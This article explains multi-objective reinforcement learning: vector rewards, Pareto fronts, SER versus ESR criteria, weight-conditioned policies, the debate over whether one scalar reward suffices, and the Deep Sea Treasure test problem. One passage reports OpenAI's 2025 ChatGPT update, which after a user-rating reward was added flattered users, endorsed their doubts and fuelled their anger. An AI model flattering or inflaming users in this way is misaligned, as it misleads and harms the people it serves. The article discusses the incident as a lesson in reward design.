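# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with trade-offs chosen by the user

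## Rewards with several parts, and what makes a policy good

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once. The goals might be speed, safety and fuel economy for a car, or relieving symptoms and avoiding side effects for a medical treatment. These goals usually conflict, so no single behavior is best for all of them, and the right choice depends on how much of one goal the user would give up for another. The field borrows most of its methods from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has only one goal.

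### One reward

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For example, in a phone app that guides a commuter to work, the state holds the commuter's position, the time and the lines now running, and the actions are to board, wait or walk. Besides a route, a policy for this task has to cover missed connections and closed stations.

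The reward for one step is a poor guide to action. Waiting ten minutes for an express costs time now and saves more later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1. Chance makes the return vary from run to run even under a fixed policy, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over many runs, which is called its value.

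Many learning algorithms use the Bellman equation instead of adding up the rewards of whole runs. In this equation, the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. The agent can then correct its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, and pick the action that looks best in each state. This relies on the return being a plain sum, which no longer holds under some kinds of preference.

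With a single reward, a policy's value from a given starting point is a single number, so all policies can be ranked by value. Discounted problems of this sort also always have an optimal policy that needs no randomness and no memory beyond the current state. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) starts from this standard theorem.

### Several rewards

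A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps this whole apparatus and changes one part of it. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, γ is the discount factor, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. The new part is **R**, which returns a vector reward: one number for each of the *d* objectives, where *d* is at least two. Adding these vectors up over time gives each policy π a value vector,

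$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right],$$

which lists the total reward the policy should collect, on average, on each objective.

Hayes and colleagues use journey planning as an example, with travel time, cost, comfort and reliability as the objectives. The simpler example here uses only time and comfort. Suppose a city offers five policies for getting to work, each based on one means of transport. Their value vectors are invented and scaled so that 10 is the best possible score, and a high score on time means a quick trip. The last two columns give weighted totals for two commuters, Ana, who weights time at 0.8 and comfort at 0.2, and Ben, who weights time at 0.3 and comfort at 0.7.

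| Policy | Time | Comfort | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Tram | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Bus | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Regional train | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| River boat | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

Ana should take the metro and Ben the boat. Neither is mistaken, and more facts about the metro or the boat wouldn't make them agree. The table's two middle columns fully describe the policies' average performance, but they don't determine which policy is best.

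The tram beats the bus on both time and comfort, so anyone who likes speed and comfort at all should prefer the tram. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no policy dominates, and in this city it contains the vectors of every option except the bus. We can't use dominance to rank two policies on the front, such as the metro and the tram.

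Judging a policy requires a utility function, which turns a vector of outcomes into one number that measures how much a given user likes it. Researchers usually assume only that the function is monotonically increasing, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of any other, raises the utility. Roijers and colleagues call this a minimal demand and find it hard to think of a natural preference that violates it. The assumption also justifies ruling out the bus without knowing any commuter's preferences.

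The totals in the table come from the simplest utility function, the linear one:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + \dots + w_d V_d^{\pi}.$$

The weights **w** are non-negative and sum to one. Combining objectives in this way, or by any other formula, is called scalarisation. Roijers and colleagues compare weights to prices, using the example of a mine that yields several minerals. The value vector holds the expected kilos of each mineral, the weights are the day's prices per kilo (rescaled to sum to one), and the weighted sum is proportional to what the haul will sell for. A weight doesn't measure importance alone, because it also depends on the units of its objective, just as a price per kilo differs from a price per tonne. Ana's 0.8 would mean something quite different if the time column ran from 0 to 100.

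If everyone's utility is linear, the city can drop the regional train as well as the bus. Let *w* be the weight on time, with 1 − *w* on comfort. The boat is best when *w* is below 0.375, the tram from there up to two thirds, and the metro above that. These three policies form a convex coverage set, a set that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The regional train is on the Pareto front, but it is not in this set because no weights make it best. In some problems, the same is true of most of the front. Where two policies tie, the set needs only one of them.

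Coverage sets can be small even when the task is complicated. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduces a test problem called Minecart, in which a cart uses fuel to leave its base, mine two kinds of ore and bring them back to sell. The state is continuous and the yield of each dig is random. In the default set-up, the possible weights divide into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, the weight on fuel is so high that the cart should collect nothing. In others, it should favour one ore or collect whichever is quicker to reach, and accelerate more gently as the weight on fuel increases.

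This bears on an old disagreement about what counts as a solution to a multi-objective problem. Much of the earlier work defined it as the Pareto front. Both surveys argue that one should first ask what is known about the users' utility functions and which kinds of policy the users would accept, and then derive the set to compute from that. The Pareto front may turn out to be the right set, but it is often far larger than necessary and takes a lot of computation to find, some of it spent on policies that nobody would pick. The objection is strong when something is known about the users. If nothing is known beyond "more is better", and random choice is ruled out, the same reasoning gives the Pareto front.

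Choosing at random between two options can give a better average than a third option chosen every time. Suppose a commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between the tram and the boat. Over a year the average comes to (4.5, 7.5), which beats the regional train's (4, 7) on both counts. More generally, Hayes and colleagues note that once users accept random mixtures, the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to serve every monotonically increasing utility function, including the non-linear ones. But no single morning scores (4.5, 7.5), because the commuter takes either the tram or the boat. Whether the average matters depends on what the commuter cares about.

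### The average run or each run

Suppose a user's utility is the product of two objectives, so a high score on one is worthless if the other is zero. One policy returns (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another always returns (4, 4).

If we average the rewards first, the lottery gives (5, 5), which has a utility of 5 × 5 = 25. The sure thing has a utility of 4 × 4 = 16, so the lottery is better. If we instead apply the utility function to each run and then average, the lottery's utility is zero, because every run gives 10 × 0 or 0 × 10. The sure thing still has a utility of 16, so it is now better.

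Both calculations are legitimate, and they answer different questions. The utility of the expected outcome averages over runs and then applies the utility function:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right).$$

The expected utility of the outcome applies the utility function to every run and then averages:

$$\text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right].$$

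SER stands for "scalarised expected returns" and ESR for "expected scalarised returns". Roijers and colleagues illustrated the difference with a similar lottery, (3, 0) or (0, 3) against a sure (1, 1), and added a rule of thumb for choosing between the criteria. SER fits when the same user runs the policy many times and the results add up. A hundred rounds of the earlier lottery yield about (500, 500), against (400, 400) from the sure option, so a user who cares about the total is right to gamble. ESR fits when the policy runs only once, or when each run serves a different user.

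Medicine is the standard example of a problem that calls for ESR. A policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient no relief and no side effects, looks good on average but leaves every patient with reason to be dissatisfied. Hayes and colleagues point out that whether ESR suits a commuting problem depends on the circumstances. If an employer is relaxed about arrival times, early arrivals make up for late ones and the average matters. ESR applies when the employer fines every late arrival.

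For a linear utility function the distinction disappears, since a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. With equal weights the lottery scores 5 and the sure thing 4 under either criterion. The same identity lets a designer who knows the weights apply them to every single reward,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right],$$

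and hand the result to any standard algorithm as an ordinary one-reward problem. This convenience goes a long way towards explaining why linear weights dominate the field.

The shortcut behind those algorithms fails when the utility function is non-linear. Suppose the utility is again the product, there is no discounting, and the agent reaches a fork where it can collect either (5, 0) or (0, 5) before the run ends. If it has already collected (10, 0), it should take (0, 5), for a utility of 50 instead of 0, but if it has collected (0, 10), it should take (5, 0). The right action depends on past rewards, so a policy that sees only the current state cannot be right in both cases. The usual fix is to add the running total of past rewards to the state, which makes the problem larger. Under SER, a policy's utility depends on its average rewards over all possible runs, so the best action at one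 fork can also depend on what the policy would do at forks that the current run never reaches.

Researchers have studied ESR less than the other criterion. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used it, although they thought it the better fit for many real tasks. Hayes and colleagues later still called ESR understudied and listed its lack of a defined coverage set as an open problem. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*. Their set is based on stochastic dominance, which compares the full distribution of returns, whereas Pareto dominance compares only averages. They showed how to learn the set in a simple setting with repeated one-step choices. Averages are not enough under ESR because the lottery and a policy that always returns (5, 5) have the same value vector, yet a user with the product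 utility would rate them 0 and 25.

### One user, many users

How a designer should train the agent depends on when the users' preferences become known. If the utility function is known beforehand and will stay put, one policy is enough. With linear weights this is ordinary reinforcement learning; with a non-linear function it takes methods built for the purpose, though the product is still a single policy for a single kind of user. (Whether one number can always do justice to several goals is a separate dispute.)

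Often the user's preferences become known only shortly before a policy is needed. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that trades travel delays against pollution, where the operator buys pollution credits at a price that changes every day. Planning again each day may take too long, so the operator can instead compute a coverage set once and look up the policy that suits each day's price. In other cases, nobody can state the weights even then. For example, the members of a town council may disagree about how to weigh a faster rail link against a spoiled view, but the council can still choose from a set of finished policies whose consequences are spelled out. Roijers and colleagues base this on a well-known finding from decision analysis that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to pick from actual alternatives.

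The main drawback of this approach is the size of the set. The simplest way to build one is to run a single-policy method repeatedly with different weights, which wastes computation whenever two runs arrive at the same policy. More efficient searches choose the next weights to try or reuse results from earlier runs. But the number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so a method that works well with two objectives may be impractical with eight.

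A weight-conditioned policy avoids the need to store a set of policies. It is one neural network that takes both the state and the user's weights as input, so that π(*a* | *s*, **w**) gives the probability of action *a* in state *s* for a user with weights **w**. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that the best policies for similar weights tend to share much of their structure, so training them separately means learning the same skills more than once.

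At the start of each training episode, the program draws a weight vector at random. The network receives those weights along with every state in the episode. The environment returns vector rewards, and the training step uses the same weights to merge them into one number, then adjusts the network so that actions with a high weighted sum become more likely. Over many episodes, training covers the whole range of weights. After training, a user can set the weights, or change them in the middle of a run, and the behaviour should adjust without further learning.

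A network that trains for a long stretch on weights that favour speed may lose what it learned about comfort. To counter this, Abels and colleagues, who built one of the early deep networks of this kind, used every stored experience twice, once under the current weights and once under weights drawn at random from those met earlier. A vector reward records what happened independently of the user's weights, so the program can re-score an old experience for a new user. But if a cart has spent weeks avoiding the mines, re-scoring its experiences does little to help a user who wants ore. The team therefore kept a separate store of complete past runs, chosen so that their returns were spread as widely as possible over the objectives.

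Another kind of reuse, relabelling, can backfire. Some methods take a finished run and replace the weights that the user requested with the trade-off that the agent actually achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem in a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Its early runs all achieve much the same poor trade-off, so after relabelling, the network trains on a narrow cluster of weights instead of the full range it needs.

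Rewarding a weighted sum still leaves open when to do the summing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk in a style set by five weights, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. One version merged the rewards immediately. Another estimated separately for each objective how much better an action was than the policy's average, and merged those estimates later. In the first of two software set-ups, early merging made the robot respond about twice as strongly when a weight went up (a slope of 0.454 against 0.232), but it also disturbed the other four objectives more than twice as much (0.285 against 0.108). In the second set-up, the responses were nearly equal (0.510 against 0.485), and late merging again disturbed the other objectives less, though by a smaller margin. Early merging's much stronger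 response may therefore be specific to the first set-up's software.

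## Why several goals are usually merged into one reward

Most designers, for good reasons, merge the goals into a single reward before training starts, so the agent never receives the separate scores. Hayes and colleagues say this is common even for problems that plainly have several objectives.

### The case for one number

A learning algorithm has to tell whether a change to the policy is an improvement. It always can if each policy has a single value, because single values give a total order over policies. Value vectors give only a partial order, so the algorithm often can't tell which of two policies is better, as with the metro and the boat.

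The agent also has to choose a single action at each step. When a car turns left or right at a junction, the choice settles any conflict between speed and comfort for that moment. Roijers and colleagues accept this, and say that somebody always reduces the vector of rewards to a single utility before a policy runs, even if a user does so implicitly by picking from a list. Supporters and critics of a single reward therefore both merge the goals eventually, but they disagree about when to do it and who should choose the formula.

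Merging the goals into one reward at the start lets designers use standard methods, because the Bellman equation needs rewards that can be added together over time. The best policy then needs no memory or randomness, so it is easier to learn and check.

A single score is also convenient for research because it lets a team rank two algorithms. Roy (2024) points out in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies report results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. Many researchers have therefore never had to write one, although the choice of reward can decide whether a real application succeeds.

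If the user's utility is linear, known and fixed, merging the goals into one reward loses nothing, because the merged problem has the same best policy as the original. Some tasks hardly need weights, such as trading, where gains and losses are already measured in money. Even with known linear weights, Roijers and colleagues suggest that keeping the rewards separate may be useful, because in large problems the value of each objective may be easier to estimate than the value of the merged reward.

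All this depends on linearity. Suppose that the utility is the product of two objectives, u(x, y) = xy, and that a run has two steps with rewards (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and no discounting. Compare the utility of the whole run with the sum of the utilities of its steps:

$$u(\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{r}_2) = (x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$$

$$u(\mathbf{r}_1) + u(\mathbf{r}_2) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$$

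The terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ each multiply one step's x by the other step's y, so an agent that adds up per-step utilities never receives them. Roijers and colleagues give a numerical example with a utility function that penalizes totals for falling short of an ideal point, here (3, 3), and gives most weight to the objective with the larger shortfall. A run that collects (0, 3) and then (3, 0) reaches the ideal exactly, so its utility is 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03.

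### How designers find the weights

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the usual workflow with a reservoir that feeds a power plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each step, and a penalty for each step at which farms get too little water. The agent trains on the sum of these terms. If the resulting policy runs the dam poorly, the designer changes the numbers and trains again, repeating this until the behaviour is acceptable. The same process can produce a reward for a truck that has to balance safety, time and energy.

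OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar loop at a much larger scale. The company trains its ChatGPT models on many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It reports that the weighting of these signals shapes the models' final behaviour. In April 2025, an update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Because several changes were made at once, it is not known how much the new signal contributed.

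Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to the workflow. One is that the designer tests one way of merging the objectives at a time and stops at an acceptable result, which may be far from the best available.

They also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to others. Whoever sets the rewards has to guess what the government wants from the reservoir and how the agent will respond. Doubling the reward for power may not double the power generated. Similarly, in the commuting example, raising the weight on time from 0.40 to 0.65 changes nothing because the tram is still the best option, but raising it further to 0.70 switches the commuter to the metro.

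Another complaint is that a merged reward makes an agent's decisions hard to explain. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has only one merged value, it can answer only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then see whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

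Another objection is that some preferences don't fit an additive reward. Hayes and colleagues mention that fairness between several people may be hard or impossible to write as one reward, and that many people may find it unacceptable to add ethical concerns and economic ones together. The last objection is that people change their minds. When they do, an agent with a single merged reward needs retraining, whereas a system that already holds several policies can switch between them.

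These objections vary in force. The ones about blind search and engineers' guesses apply even to users with linear utility, because they concern finding the weights. A designer could respond by training at many weights and letting the user compare the results, but that is already a multi-objective method. Logging the separate scores while training on their sum would partly meet the objection about explanations. But logs record only what the agent did, and the owner is asking about what it didn't do. Answering that requires a value estimate for each objective. The objection to retraining concerns only the time and computation it takes, which may be trivial for a small simulation.

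As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil. A piston has to bring the plates together quickly and smoothly, so the controller should keep both engagement time and torque loss low. Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2012) used one discounted reward that covered both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. Brys and colleagues (2013) tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier ones.

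This supports the objection about blind search, since the first team stopped at an acceptable policy when better ones were achievable. It supports learning from vectors less strongly, because a utility function also merges the objectives. Hayes and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, and a second team that makes more attempts will often do better on any problem.

### A language model with two rewards

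Weights can fail even when everyone agrees on them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on several rewards at once. In one task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call outside software tools. It received a format reward of 0 or 1 for laying out its answer correctly and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for choosing the right tool and filling in the right details.

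The usual practice is to add the rewards and train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question. GRPO takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces that answer.

Liu and colleagues found that this last step erases differences. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and a group of two answers. If one answer meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, which GRPO turns into −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO produces the same values, so meeting the second goal adds nothing to the training signal. Their method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer meets both goals.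 Across five runs of the tool task, GDPO reached higher scores on both rewards, and on a mathematics contest it raised two models' accuracy by up to 6.3% and 2.3%.

Changing the weights didn't always help either, because when one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model often optimized the easier one regardless of the weights. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one had passed a threshold worked more reliably. This merges the rewards non-linearly, which is safe here because the model is scored only once, on the finished answer, so there are no rewards to sum over time.

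He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found another complication on the same tool task. With equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off after about 30 training steps, while the format reward barely moved until then. Small random differences in the correctness scores then outweighed useful differences in format. They therefore recalculated the weights at every step to favour the reward whose scores varied most relative to their average. This raised accuracy on a public test of tool calling in all four of their comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points.

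Their results also qualify Liu and colleagues' claim that separate rescaling is consistently better. Separate rescaling scored higher than ordinary GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower on a model twice that size (35.6% against 36.3%).

The changing weights in He and colleagues' method help with training and don't represent anyone's preferences; a user's priorities enter as separate multipliers. A designer who tunes a single set of weights by hand is using it both to help training and to set priorities. If utility is linear, the policy that maximizes the merged reward also maximizes the utility, but a given training method may fail to find it.

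### Is one number enough?

The most general case for using a single reward comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received number. Roijers and colleagues point out that the hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives, but implies that a designer can always convert them by first choosing a scalarisation function and then building a one-reward problem whose additive returns match it.

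In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that multi-objective learning is a specialised case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They agreed that one number may suffice for some abilities, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge, but thought others were inherently multi-objective. For example, a speaker may want to persuade a listener now and also keep the listener's trust for later. They answered the charge of specialisation by pointing out that a single reward is a vector of length one, so vectors are the general case. This is correct as a matter of definition, but it settles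 little, because methods for single rewards would still be general enough if every vector problem could be converted to a single reward.

Their evidence from biology is also inconclusive. Animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, and these work on different time scales, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a single signal could not combine these drives. But it could if the weight given to each drive changed with the animal's condition, so that food counted for more as hunger grew.

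Two of their arguments are stronger. Weighted sums can miss good compromises, as the regional train showed on a small scale, and some preferences cannot be represented by any numerical score. Someone with a lexicographic preference, for example, compares options on safety alone and considers speed only to break ties. Real users may not have such preferences, since a passenger who refused even the slightest extra risk to save any amount of time would have trouble justifying most journeys.

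Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) addressed the dispute in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by stating exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. They consider a user who compares prospects, which are probability distributions over possible histories of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the user's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

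| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The user can compare any two prospects, if only to call them equally good | A council that cannot compare a faster rail link with a spoiled view at all |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Tram over boat, boat over metro, metro over tram |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged | Quick trips, subject to a limit on average energy use |
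| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety first, whatever the cost in time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two prospects multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | A product of two objectives, applied to each run |

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they guarantee a utility function over histories whose average ranks all prospects. That is nearly enough for a reward: pay the agent, at every step, the change in utility that the step brings, and the payments will add up to the utility of the whole history. The trouble is that such a payment can depend on everything that came before. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence, and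 the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* then takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the Bellman recursion for a single history. The discount factor may differ from step to step.

The fork in the earlier product example breaks the last condition. At the start of a run, (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equally good, but after a step that yields (10, 0), (0, 5) is better by 50. Multiplying a difference of zero by any factor cannot give 50. Under ESR, adding the running total to the state fixes this.

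A failure of independence is a more serious problem, because no amount of memory in the agent fixes it. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and separately show that limits on averages can break independence. The following example combines the two, using invented numbers. An operator wants the quickest trips whose average energy use stays within a limit. Plan A saves 4 minutes a trip and uses exactly the permitted energy. Plan B saves 10 minutes but goes 2 units over, so the operator must choose A. Now suppose the taxi must follow plan C on half of all trips, which saves no time and stays 2 units under the limit. Combined with C, plan A saves 2 minutes on average and plan B saves 5, and both keep within the limit, so the operator should switch to B. No reward ranks all these plans and combinations as the operator does.

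The same happens with non-linear utilities under SER. In the earlier lottery, for example, a coin toss between two worthless outcomes was worth 25. Whether a single reward can exist therefore depends partly on the choice between SER and ESR.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action also cannot express some tasks with no obvious conflict between objectives, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. In an example that Bowling and colleagues retell, an agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes either action optimal in either state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. The 2021 paper includes efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has a suitable reward and construct one if it does.

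### A reward that exists and a reward the designer knows

Ana and Ben, the two commuters, both have linear preferences that meet all five conditions, so a single reward can represent Ana's preferences and another can represent Ben's. But a designer who has to train the agent before meeting either of them can't use the existence of these rewards to choose between the metro and the boat.

Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for building the reward, but it takes the user's preferences as input. In practice, somebody would have to ask the user to compare gambles over whole histories, which is harder than asking them to choose between finished policies. The theorem therefore addresses the objection that some preferences don't fit an additive reward, but not the objections about blind search, engineers' guesses and users changing their minds.

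The distinction also came up in a discussion of AI safety. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argued for using several objectives. A reader asked whether the method wasn't just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The result of a formula that combines the vector can always be called a single objective. The reader then named two things a person can't do with a single function: inspect the separate values, and change the formula while the agent is running.

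The point about changing the formula doesn't fully apply when the state includes the user's current weights, as it does for a weight-conditioned policy, because the weighted sum is then an ordinary single reward. The designer has to keep the separate scores only long enough to compute that sum for each user. Vamplew and colleagues' best argument against "Reward is enough" is therefore about adaptation. An agent that has received only the merged number can't work out what reward it would have received under other weights, so it has no basis for adapting when the user's priorities change.

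### One objective as a special case

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating ordinary reinforcement learning as multi-objective reinforcement learning with only one objective. The single reward becomes a vector of length one, and the utility function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged.

The purpose is to separate what happens in the environment from how much the user likes it. In standard practice, several of the user's choices are hidden in the set-up. One is the discount factor, which helps determine whether an agent takes a small gold nugget nearby or walks to a larger one farther away. Another is the attitude to risk, since a cautious user may care about the average of the worst tenth of runs rather than the average of all runs. The 2024 proposal makes both into settings of the utility function. An agent could then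 learn policies for many settings together, and the user could compare the results before choosing.

One of the paper's examples is a mining company that can carry on as usual or gamble on exploratory digging. If it mines too little to fulfil its contracts, it pays a penalty *p* and suffers damage *h* to its reputation, which nobody can price. The utility of a run is

$$u_h = d \cdot (\text{amount mined}) - c \cdot (p + h),$$

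where *d* is the price per unit, and *c* is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that the price is 1, the contracts require 100 units and the penalty is 40. Normal work always yields 110 units, and exploration yields 300 or 20 with equal probability. Normal work has a utility of 110 and exploration an expected utility of 140 − *h*/2, so exploring is better whenever the damage to the company's reputation is below 60. The managers don't need an exact price for their reputation, only a view on whether it exceeds 60.

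Utility functions of this kind also don't have to keep rising as the agent collects more of a resource. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues suggest one that falls once the agent has collected more than a target amount, so that the agent has no reason to take resources that other agents need. A designer could write the same preference into the reward, but would then have to fix the target before training.

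The paper acknowledges that the framework has drawbacks. Non-linear utilities bring back the problem with the Bellman equation, and the designer has to choose between SER and ESR. They can also complicate reward shaping, the practice of adding small bonuses to guide early learning. With a single additive reward, designers can choose bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged, but a non-linear utility can remove that guarantee, and the bonuses may then need an objective of their own. The paper argues from examples like the mine and reports no experiments, so it doesn't test whether users with only one objective would gain enough to justify the added complexity.

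## Deep Sea Treasure: a game in which weights miss most of the best policies

Deep Sea Treasure is a small computer game in which a submarine looks for treasure and has to trade the treasure's value against the time it takes to find it. Peter Vamplew and four co-authors published it in 2011 as part of a set of test problems, and researchers have used it to compare multi-objective methods ever since. Eight of the ten policies on its Pareto front cannot be picked with any weights, compared with one of the four options in the commuting example, the regional train.

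*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the original rules. The sea is a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep, and the submarine can reach about 60 of the squares. It starts in the top-left corner and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. If it bumps into the seabed, it stays where it is, but the step still counts. Every step gives a time reward of −1. The treasure reward is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, which ends the dive. Nothing in the game depends on chance.

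Treasures farther from the start are worth more. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the ten original values, which the table shows with the length of the shortest route to each treasure. The last column shows the value a treasure at that distance would need to lie on a straight line between the nearest and farthest treasures.

| Treasure | Steps | Value on the straight line |
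|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124.0 |

All ten routes are on the Pareto front, because each larger treasure takes more steps to reach. But the eight in the middle fall well short of the line. A front that curves inwards like this is called concave.

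### Why no weights pick the middle

A user with linear utility puts a price *c* on each step, in units of treasure, and scores a dive as the treasure minus *c* times the number of steps. The farthest treasure beats the nearest when

$$124 - 19c > 1 - c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \tfrac{123}{18} \approx 6.83.$$

At exactly that penalty per step, the nearest and farthest treasures tie at −5.8, and the other eight score between −18.5 and −64.8. A lower penalty raises the farthest treasure's score the most, because it takes the most steps to reach, and a higher penalty reduces the nearest treasure's score the least. So the user always ends up with the treasure worth 124 or the one worth 1.

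Many reasonable users would want a policy other than the two that weights can find. Someone with enough air for 10 steps should take the treasure worth 16, and someone with enough for 14 should take the one worth 50. If they can choose only between those two policies, both have to settle for the treasure worth 1, because they would run out of air following the other.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that merging the objectives has fundamental limits as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. Shah and Jeewa (2025) recently confirmed the arithmetic by experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. They trained an agent on the game with eleven settings of linear weights, spaced 0.1 apart, and repeated the training ten times. The eleven settings produced only two policies,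 one for the nearest treasure and one for the farthest. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, which reduced the value of the farthest treasure from 124 to 18.6, but the front was still concave enough that linear weights favoured only the two extremes.

A finer grid of weights would not help in this game, although Shah and Jeewa attribute part of the trouble to the difficulty of choosing good weights. With linear weights, a correct learner should also abandon any middle treasure it finds during training, because a middle treasure is never the best answer. Shah and Jeewa noticed the agent doing this with some middle treasures, and they suspect a bias towards certain regions.

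Their results also show that hypervolume, a common measure of a set of solutions, can hide the failure. Hypervolume is the area that the set dominates, measured from a deliberately poor reference point, and a larger area is supposed to mean a better set. The two extremes alone scored 777.7, or 97% of the full front's 801.8, so a researcher who looked only at hypervolume might conclude that linear weights had almost solved the game.

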